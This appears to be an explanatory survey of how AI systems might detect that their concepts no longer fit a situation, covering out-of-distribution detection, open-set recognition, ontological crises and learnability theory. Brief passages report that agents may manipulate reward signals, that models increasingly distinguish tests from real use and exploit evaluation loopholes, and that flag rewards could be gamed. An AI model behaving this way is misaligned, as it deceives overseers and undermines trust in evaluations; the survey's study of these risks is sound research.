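# Training AI systems to notice when their own concepts no longer fit the situation

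## What it means for a system's concepts to stop fitting

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of categories and variables a system uses to represent the world. For a program that sorts photographs, it may be a short list of labels. For a self-driving car, it includes the types of object the software can track and the quantities it records for each, such as position and speed. Designers and training data determine most of the ontology before the system is put to use, but situations outside it continue to arise. A medical classifier may receive scans of a disease that nobody had described when its developers collected their data. The software of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

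An ontology failure occurs when no category or variable in a system's ontology adequately describes the situation. Researchers have tried to build systems that detect these failures and raise a flag, which is any output that signals that the system's concepts may not fit. The flag may be a number crossing a threshold, a robot's request for help, or a chatbot's reply that a question has no answer as posed.

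Ontology failure is easy to mistake for label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known category applies, assuming that one does. Engineers have good tools for label uncertainty, and much of the trouble in this field comes from applying those tools to ontology failure.

### A blurred cat and an airplane

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. Some invented numbers make the problem visible. The classifier computes one score for each category and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

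p(cat) = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

Suppose a classifier gives a blurred photograph of a cat a score of 1 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Because the scores are equal, it outputs 50% for each, which describes the label uncertainty well.

Suppose the airplane gets a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since e^4 is about 54.6 and e^1 about 2.7, the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 57.3, or about 95%. The outputs must sum to one and there is no output for "neither", so all of the probability goes to "cat" and "dog". Softmax also depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of −10 and −13 would give the same 95%, so a picture that matched both categories very poorly could still be classified as a cat with high confidence.

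According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a detector should estimate the probability, given the input, that the true label is not one of the classifier's labels. A common baseline estimates this as one minus the highest softmax probability. On the two pictures above, the baseline gives the blurred cat 0.50 and the airplane 0.05, though the airplane should score higher. These numbers are made up, but Li and colleagues found this confusion in standard detectors.

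Developers can add a third output for "neither", which helps with the kinds of outsider they thought to include in training. Bendale and Boult (2015) call these "known unknowns" in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* and point out that nobody can train on examples of every possible unknown object. According to Li and colleagues, an "anything else" category works only if its training examples share some structure and represent what will later turn up, and a developer who could guarantee that would have little need for a detector of surprises.

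### How training shapes what a system can represent

The airplane's score of 4 follows from how a neural network learns, even though it looks like a blunder. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units with weighted connections between them. During training, the network receives examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes so that the outputs improve. Each layer turns its input into a new set of numbers, which are the network's internal representation of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns these patterns in training instead of having them programmed by hand.

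Training produces features that help with the training task. If pointed ears separate cats from dogs, the network may learn to measure pointedness, and an airplane's tail fin may then count as evidence for "cat". A person sees at once that an airplane resembles neither animal, but telling cats from dogs doesn't require a network to measure wings or metal, so it may never encode the difference. A detector can therefore fail in two ways. The relevant information may exist in the representation and get lost on the way to the output, as with the two very low scores above, or it may never have entered the representation. A better method of reading the network can fix only the first kind of failure.

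Many systems also learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives the next state and a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. Training shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, toward higher reward over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional component. Such a world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given its history and its action, and the variables in which it makes those predictions are part of the agent's ontology. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning when they reward desirable answers and penalize undesirable ones. In every case the reward depends on what the system does. The system's reasons affect the reward only if they change something the grader can see.

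### When the model itself is missing something

A classifier's ontology is a list, so it is easy to picture how it could stop fitting. For systems that predict, the closest existing definition comes from Gansch and Adee (2023), two Bosch engineers who write about automated driving. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, they imagine a universe with exactly two planets. An observer records the planets' positions many times and builds a model that gives the probability of finding each planet in a given region. Under the model, a planet's current position is still a matter of chance, which Gansch and Adee call aleatory uncertainty. The estimated probabilities are also slightly off because the observer has made a limited number of observations. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.

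Then the planets begin to move in ways that contradict the predictions, because a third planet is pulling on them. The model has no term for a third planet, and refining the probabilities for the first two will not add one, so the observer has to rebuild the model. Gansch and Adee use the term "ontological uncertainty" for the possibility that a model entirely omits some relevant aspect of the system.

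They admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is less clear than the story suggests. When a model treats lumpy planets as points, they call the uncertainty epistemic, though one could equally say that the model lacks a variable for shape. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. In practice, surprise is the sign of ontological uncertainty.

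A system could use surprise to detect that something is wrong without being able to represent what. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever lies outside a model's chosen variables does not widen the model's error bars, because it does not enter the calculation at all. That seems right, but the third planet still moves the other two, so anyone who compares predictions with observations will notice a discrepancy. This works only if the missing thing disturbs a quantity the system measures, and does so before the damage is done. Fauriat retells Bertrand Russell's story of a bird that a farmer feeds every morning until the morning he slaughters it. The bird's predictions were perfect until then, so it had no error to notice.

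Gansch and Adee doubt that a running vehicle can do much about ontological uncertainty, and put more hope in engineers who monitor the fleet in use and update the models. Whether a system can do any of this monitoring itself is an empirical question.

### New things, new appearances and lasting changes

Inputs can also be unfamiliar when the ontology still fits them. A cartoon of a cat looks unlike every photograph in the training set, yet "cat" is still the right answer. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the right category unchanged. The airplane is an example of semantic shift, in which new kinds of things appear that the system has no category for. A useful classifier should label the cartoon and flag the airplane, so a detector that reacts to any unfamiliar appearance will also flag inputs the classifier should label.

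Two overlapping research fields study this problem with different standards of success. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, so flagging the cartoon cat may count as a success. Open-set recognition means classifying known categories correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them, so the same flag is a mistake. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, note that researchers usually test OOD detectors on images from another dataset, where both kinds of shift tend to occur together. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show which kind the detector picked up.

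How long the mismatch lasts also matters. The airplane is a single odd input, and the next picture may be a cat again. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes novelty in the open-world problem as a sudden, unannounced change in the world that training did not cover and the designers did not anticipate. One of its examples is a version of chess in which captured pieces return to the board after a delay. Each position may look ordinary, but the new rules stay in place, so an agent that keeps playing can gather evidence from one game to the next, though it plays badly in the meantime.

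A lasting change can be even harder to see. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, such as when two formerly distinct classes merge into one. The inputs may look exactly as they did before, in which case a detector that examines only inputs will miss the change.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a number, higher for inputs that seem more novel, and researchers summarize performance in two ways. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector mistakes for familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating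 out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers swap the roles of novel and familiar, so two figures called FPR@95 can measure different things.

They also show that the average can hide poor performance. They took a detector called ODIN, built on a classifier for ten categories of small photographs, and set one threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the detector let through 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a third, which consisted of house numbers. The AUROC for the house numbers was still 0.90, which sounds respectable even though the detector missed half of them at that threshold. Outside the laboratory, an operator has to choose one threshold without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

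A further problem is that neither measure takes account of how rare novelty is. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 90% of the novel ones while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Out of a million situations, 1,000 are novel and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950. So 900 flags out of 50,850 are right, or just under 1.8%. In general, with π for the share of situations that are novel, T for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

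share of flags that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Catching every novel situation would barely help, since the share of flags that are right would still be below 2%. To make half of the flags right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about detecting break-ins to computer systems, where the false-alarm rate limits performance. A test with equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs hides this problem, because the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time on that test.

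People routinely get this wrong. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, in Science News, reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School put a nearly identical question about a disease test to 61 doctors, hospital staff and students. Fourteen correctly answered about 2%, while the most common answer was 95%. Better detectors have not eliminated the problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images in a general stream were AI-generated, nearly nine in ten alerts from the ensemble of image detectors it tested would be false. Operators who get this many false alarms tend to stop reading them.

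Lasting changes are somewhat easier to detect without false alarms. If the same detector had to flag three inputs in a row before anyone acted, and its errors were independent, false alarms would drop to about 1 in 8,000, while the catch rate would fall only to 73%. If a change were present in 1 of every 1,000 such runs, about 85% of the alarms would be right. But assuming independence is optimistic, because a foggy night can produce false alarms for hours.

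### Eliciting, rewarding and checking a flag

Any proposed method needs a signal that responds to ontology failure rather than to label uncertainty or a change in appearance. Whether developers can elicit such a signal depends partly on whether the system's representation contains the necessary information.

It is unclear whether developers can reward a system for flagging novel situations without teaching it to raise flags for their own sake. Simple rewards encourage either too few flags or too many. When 1 situation in 1,000 is novel, a system that never raises a flag is right 99.9% of the time, so rewarding accuracy alone makes never flagging nearly optimal. Rewarding each novelty caught, with no penalty for false alarms, makes it best to flag everything. A more careful reward may still teach the system to recognize when graders like to see a flag rather than when its concepts have failed.

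Without an independent way to establish which situations were in fact novel, nobody can tell which of a detector's flags are false positives. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a case from finance in which an independent check was possible. A detector had flagged large movements in the price of stock-index futures as news events, and these flags could be compared with the official calendar of economic announcements.

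There is no authoritative record of when a system's concepts stop fitting the world. Experimenters can create such failures by withholding a category from training or changing the rules of a game, and they then know the right answer for every case. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a model that flags every failure created for a test may still not flag failures in deployment.

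## Theory: what happens to an agent's goals, and what detection can guarantee

When the observer of the two planets rebuilds the model, only the predictions change. An agent that acts on its model also has a goal, which may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc assumes that a programmer gives the agent a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more desirable states in the agent's ontology. Suppose the agent's model comes from classical physics and its goal is to hold a region at a certain temperature. In that model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If a quantum model replaces it, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the utility function has nothing to apply to. The agent may predict the world better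 than before but be unable to rank outcomes.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whichever model the agent uses to interpret them. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximizes the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want in the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

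### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. For example, an agent stands in a corridor that its model divides into four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor then turns out to have five cells.

The translation needs a map, φ, that gives for each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The new utilities follow from the old:

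utility of new state s = sum over old states t of φ(t given s) × utility of t

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that best allows each model to be used in place of the other. Translating a state from the five-cell model into the four-cell model, predicting the effect of a step there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the five-cell model directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will see. A program measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and adjusted the maps step by step to reduce it.

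The best of ten runs matched each end of the corridor with the same end in the old model, and it matched the cells beside the ends with their old counterparts. It split the extra middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, which is the desired result.

The example is an easy case for the method, though, because the sensors identify the right end directly in both models. If the goal had been to stand one step from the left end, the same map would give the second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, but there is no reason to think the designer would be half satisfied with the middle cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions.

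The bigger limitation for detection is that the agent in the paper already has the five-cell model. Noticing the failure of the four-cell model would be easy in this corridor. Under that model, an agent that starts at the left end and steps right three times must see the right end. It actually sees neither end, an observation with probability zero under the model. A noisier model would give the observation a small probability, and the agent would have to decide how improbable its observations must be before it doubts the model.

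### When features that went together come apart

An agent can keep all of its variables and still lose a concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the stopping of the heart. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that uses this definition and would therefore arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The definition had worked because a stopped heart always occurred with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, until surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for what happens when the correlated features behind a label stop occurring together and the label no longer applies as well. They think that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features.

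Trained systems often rely on one feature from the bundle, and the training data may not distinguish the correct one from the others. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training. When researchers moved it, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right side of the level. Franklin and colleagues also mention a classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from medical images. It was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

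Franklin and colleagues propose concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This is more a goal than a method, because it doesn't settle which part of the meaning to preserve when the parts conflict. For example, doctors adopted brain death as a definition of death, but records from before the first transplant would not have dictated that choice. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if medicine learns to reconstruct brains. Their practical advice is to keep retraining systems and to test them on varied data.

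Splintering gives a detector something definite to look for. A system that measures heartbeat and brain activity separately can detect when they diverge in a patient, even if it cannot classify that patient. This is less than de Blanc asks for, because it does not translate the goal, but it may be enough to raise a flag. It works only for features that the system measures.

### Would a reliable identifier prove too much?

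Some researchers hope to carry human concepts over to an AI's model automatically. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the research organization ARC, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the usual example, an AI predicts what will happen in a vault that holds a diamond. People want a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal computations and reports whether the diamond is still there, even in cases too complicated for people to judge.

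*Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that a fully reliable method of producing reporters can exist. Suppose a method trains a reporter on cases that people can label. The reporter never answers "yes" wrongly, and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. Anyone could then add that case to the training set and run the method again. Repeating this seems to lead eventually to correct answers in every case, including those where people would first have to revise their concept of a diamond. But how they should revise it depends on what they value, and the training set contained only answers to factual questions. The essay does not give a formal proof.

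Commenters on the essay found real flaws in its argument. One gave the example of judging whether Hungarian texts up to a certain length are about astrology. A trivial method could handle slightly longer texts by deleting a blank space at the end. Each round would solve a few new cases, and this could continue forever without the system learning anything more about astrology. The essay's writers conceded that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases.

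The argument also depends heavily on the demand for perfect reliability. If each round were only 99% reliable and errors were independent, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake would be about 37%. One proposal was to train several reporters on different sensors and accept only the answers on which they all agree. Another commenter replied with an example in which each predictor is 99% safe but combining them adds no safety, because they all make the same mistakes.

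The objection that matters most for detection is that two settings can agree on the label of every easy case but have opposite answers for some hard case. A method given only the easy cases can't tell which setting it is in, so if it must never be wrong, it has to refuse to answer the hard case. The reply was that this reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. That doesn't seem right, because the objection rules out only a guarantee against every error, which ordinary statistical learning doesn't provide.

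A system could instead answer only while the features that went together in training still do, and decline when they diverge. Another commenter proposed letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" and pointed out that a planner could choose among plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". The essay's argument doesn't apply to a system that refuses, because such a system doesn't have to keep extending its concepts forever.

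The paper's best reply uses the example of a pet dog. A surgical robot finds a plan that would leave the dog healthy by every ordinary check but mirror-reversed, including its biochemistry. The dog would starve because no food on Earth could sustain it. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, however, and so is mirror-reversing a diamond. Every new case differs from the training cases in some respect, so the system needs a way to distinguish the differences that matter, and an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules can't list them. A system that refused after any unfamiliar change would save the dog, but it would also refuse many harmless plans. Refusal is a workable policy where false alarms do little harm and other plans are available, but it doesn't give the system a way to detect when its concepts no longer fit.

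### Why familiar data cannot settle what is novel

The argument from two indistinguishable settings reappears, with proofs, in the theory of OOD detection. In learning theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm comes as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error once it has enough examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a paper of theirs from 2022, asked when OOD detection meets this standard. Their detector trains only on familiar inputs. In use it receives a mixture in which an unknown share α is novel, and it has to classify the familiar inputs and put the novel ones in an extra category. Its error is:

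total error = (1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on novel inputs

Suppose half of the familiar inputs and half of the novel ones fall in a region where the two are indistinguishable, and the detector handles everything else perfectly. If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting everything in the shared region gives a total error of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, while flagging everything there gives 45%. If 90% are novel, the two figures swap. The training data contain no novel inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and the algorithm produces the same detector. That detector must be far from the best in at least one case.

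Fang and colleagues generalize this by showing that detection is learnable only if the lowest total error equals the weighted sum of the lowest errors on familiar and novel inputs taken separately. In the example, both separate minimums are zero, since accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and flagging everything makes none on novel ones, but the lowest total error is 5%. If there are no limits on which inputs may appear, the condition fails for any family that includes detectors that differ on which inputs to flag. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, so the problem doesn't come from having to set a threshold.

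Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which may contain familiar inputs that haven't appeared yet or novel ones that never will in training. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection remains unlearnable for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. For standard neural networks with no overlap, they find that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. If any of them could be novel, a detector could safely accept only the images it had already seen.

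*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector has some source of novel inputs that reduces it to guessing. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images is only guessing if it also accepts 95% of the images from a novel source. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a related result for detectors that reduce each input to one score. Under a mild condition, several different sources can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which treats detection as learning a category from positive examples alone, quotes Natarajan's 1987 remark that an arbitrary distribution can make any such learner err almost all the time.

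### Assumptions that make detection possible

These are worst cases, and detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tried to explain this gap by asking what must be true of the data for detection to work. They also relaxed the standard used by Fang and colleagues, who required a single limit on the number of examples that holds for every allowed situation. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered learners that eventually stop with a good detector, but with no preset limit on how much data they need.

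| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable with no limit on the data needed? | Learnable with a limit known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of bounded size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of bounded size |
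| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes | No |

The "no" in the top row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. After any finite sample, infinitely many pairs of familiar and novel distributions still fit the data, and no single detector works for all of them.

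Several of the positive results use a very cautious learner, which accepts an input only if no situation that could have produced its training examples would make that input novel. When novel inputs must lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the learner accepts whatever lies within τ of a training example. As examples accumulate, these accepted patches cover the familiar region, and a bounded region needs only a finite number of them. But that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have thousands of dimensions.

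Distance from the training data is also an unreliable sign of whether an input belongs to a known class. A cartoon cat may lie far from every training photograph, while an animal of an unknown species may lie very close to one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that distance may separate known from unknown classes in the internal representation of a suitably trained network, though a network that learned only cats and dogs may not encode the features that distinguish an airplane.

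Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. If designers face only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly the best on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty allowed alongside it. They think images with clearly different content and style can meet such conditions, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Each of these positive results requires designers to supply some knowledge of what novel inputs will be like. A model of the familiar data isn't enough, because the probability that an input is novel also depends on what novel inputs look like.

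### Certifying a batch of new data, or rejecting it

A learner that could examine some of the new data would need to assume less about it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labeled training examples and a batch of unlabeled inputs from wherever the classifier will be used. The learner must either reject the batch or accept it and provide a classifier, under two rules:

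- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is, with high probability, at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts with high probability.

The definition excludes the two degenerate strategies that simple rewards encourage, because always rejecting breaks completeness and always accepting breaks soundness. Soundness also follows from a proof, so nobody has to find out afterward which rejections were right. Completeness covers only the case where nothing has changed, so a learner may still reject a harmless change, such as a batch of cartoon cats that its classifier would have labeled perfectly. For one class of functions, Klivans and colleagues improve on this with a learner that accepts a whole family of well-behaved distributions.

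One of their methods checks how many new inputs fall where classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Suppose a straight line separates cats from dogs on a plot of two measurements. Many slightly different lines fit the training data almost equally well, and they disagree only in a thin region near the boundary. If few of the new inputs fall in that region, it hardly matters which line is the true one, and the learner can accept the batch. Another method compares statistics of the old and new inputs, such as the averages of each variable and of products of variables, and rejects the batch if these statistics differ too much.

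These methods assume nothing about the new inputs, but they require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the true labels to come from a simple class of functions, such as straight cuts through the space. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numerical values. Klivans and colleagues show that for convex sets, the approach's running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, although faster algorithms exist for ordinary learning.

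The amount of new data needed depends heavily on the method. For straight cuts through the origin with d variables, the version that tolerates imperfect labels uses a batch of at least C × d⁴ / (ε²δ) inputs, where δ is the allowed chance of failure and C is a large constant that the paper doesn't specify. With ten variables and ε and δ both 0.1, that is 10 million times C. If some cut labels all the data perfectly, the method based on disagreement needs only about 900 times its own constant. The proofs require these amounts, but a practical test might need less data.

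A more serious limitation for ontology failure is that the guarantee of error at most ε assumes that one function from the class correctly labels both the old and the new data. When no function does, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest combined error on the training and new data that any function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that some such dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose that the right label changes for half of all inputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same, a severe case of concept shift. Completeness requires the learner to accept the new data. But no function can match both the old and the new labels where they differ, so λ is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is almost useless. The learner can't detect the change, because it has no labels for the new data.

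The class of functions also limits which changes in the inputs a learner must detect. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a learner of this kind can also test whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, as far as the functions in its class can tell them apart. If none of those functions depends on wings or metal, a batch containing airplanes may pass the test.

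### One situation at a time

A verdict on a whole batch is of little use to a system that has to decide about a single input. An older framework, PQ learning, is better suited to this because the learner returns a classifier together with a region in which to trust it. This region must include nearly all of the training distribution, and errors on new inputs inside it must be rare. Klivans and colleagues show that a PQ learner can be used to build a learner that accepts or rejects whole batches. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to build a PQ learner from a batch learner. When the batch learner tends to reject the new batches, this is evidence that it can tell new inputs from old, and the construction uses this ability to decide which individual inputs to reject.

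Both frameworks still need a sample of the new data before they can judge any single point, and a system in its first unfamiliar situation has only one data point. Waiting for more data helps if the change lasts, as in the altered game of chess, or if many vehicles in a fleet encounter it. Isolated surprises can have little effect on the average. A system certified as 99% accurate on a batch could still get every novel input wrong if those inputs make up less than 1% of the batch.

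That leaves detectors of the kind Garov and Chaudhuri analyze, which can judge a single input if novel inputs are far enough from familiar ones. We can't confirm from training data that they will be, and the detector will classify a novel input that is too close as familiar.

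## Experiments on image classifiers shown things outside their categories

In theory, a detector may work well or hardly at all, depending on how closely novel inputs resemble familiar ones. Researchers have measured this mostly with image classifiers, because the experiment is easy to set up. They train a network on some of the categories in a collection of photographs, then check whether a detector picks out images from the others.

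### Limiting how far a category extends

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They considered support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples with a flat boundary. If such a classifier learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", however far from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that lands on that side is also labelled "dog".

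Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. They define the risk of labeling it as a ratio:

open-space risk = volume of open space labeled "dog" / total volume labeled "dog"

A classifier should keep open-space risk low and also make few errors on its training data. These aims conflict, because a "dog" region that fits tightly around the training photographs has almost no open-space risk but will miss many new dogs. Their method added a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so that "dog" no longer took up half the space.

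Bendale and Boult brought the idea to deep networks with a method called OpenMax. It replaces softmax and works on the scores that the network computes for each category:

1. For each category, average the lists of scores that the network gives to the training images it classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier for that category.
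3. For a new input, reduce the scores of the ten top-ranked categories according to these probabilities, and give the amount removed to an extra category, "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

The airplane has a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". If the curve gives a 90% probability that it is an outlier among cats, and OpenMax adjusts only the top score, it moves 90% of the "cat" score to "unknown", leaving 0.4 for "cat" and 3.6 for "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 90%.

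Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 categories, 15,000 from categories it wasn't trained on, and 15,000 "fooling images", artificial patterns that people can't recognize but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did very well on the fooling images, which raise one category's score without raising the scores of related categories, as a real photograph would. It did less well on new variants of known categories. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind of shark produces much the same scores as a familiar one, so OpenMax will probably accept it.

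### Scoring by confidence

Most later detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute a single number from its outputs or internal features. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest version, which flags an input when the highest softmax probability is low. They warned that this probability can be misleading on its own, since a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. But the network was usually even more confident about real digits, so the AUROC was still 0.90. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, the AUROC was 0.95 when the novel inputs were photographs of scenes. Results were worse when novel inputs resembled familiar ones. When they withheld five of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup messages, the AUROC was 0.75.

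Softmax discards the overall size of the scores, which is why scores of 4 and 1 give the same 95% as scores of −10 and −13. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps this information by using a quantity called energy:

energy = −log(e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … )

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. The first pair of scores has an energy of −4.05 and the second 9.95, so a detector can use energy to tell them apart. In the paper's real example, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

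Energy can't correct a score that is too high. The blurred cat, which scored 1 for both animals, has an energy of −1.69, so a detector based on energy would flag it before the airplane, as one based on softmax does.

### Scoring by distance

Other detectors ignore the scores and look at the features from which the network computes them. The standard method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It records the features of the training images and computes the average feature vector μ for each category. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary within categories and how they vary together. For a new input with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a category is:

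distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The detector flags the input if even the nearest category is far away. The full method also adjusts the input slightly and combines distances from several layers of the network.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 10 units from the average on only the second has a squared distance of 100. This scaling makes sense for familiar data, but a novel input may differ mainly in a feature that already varies a lot, and the method then gives that difference little weight.

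### An ordinary classifier as a detector

By 2021 researchers had proposed many training methods for open-set recognition, reporting large gains over the softmax baseline for most of them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of these gains came from having a better classifier. They trained three methods on the standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known categories and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across many types of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

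They then improved the baseline without adding anything designed to detect novelty. They trained it for longer, varied the training images more and used label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the six standard benchmarks, its AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability raised it to 0.830. The best specialized method they retrained reached 0.825 with the same improvements, up from 0.782. On average over the six benchmarks, the two differed by 0.03 percentage points.

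Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known categories and its ability to detect images from outside them. Standard training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated probabilities are true. With unlimited data, this would produce a classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. But calibration on the known categories doesn't guarantee low confidence on an image from outside them. The explanation also has to assume that classifiers will be less confident on such images, which is true often enough to produce the correlation.

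Vaze and colleagues also criticized the benchmarks. In a typical test, a network learned to recognize airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and then had to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. A detector could succeed by reacting to colors or backgrounds.

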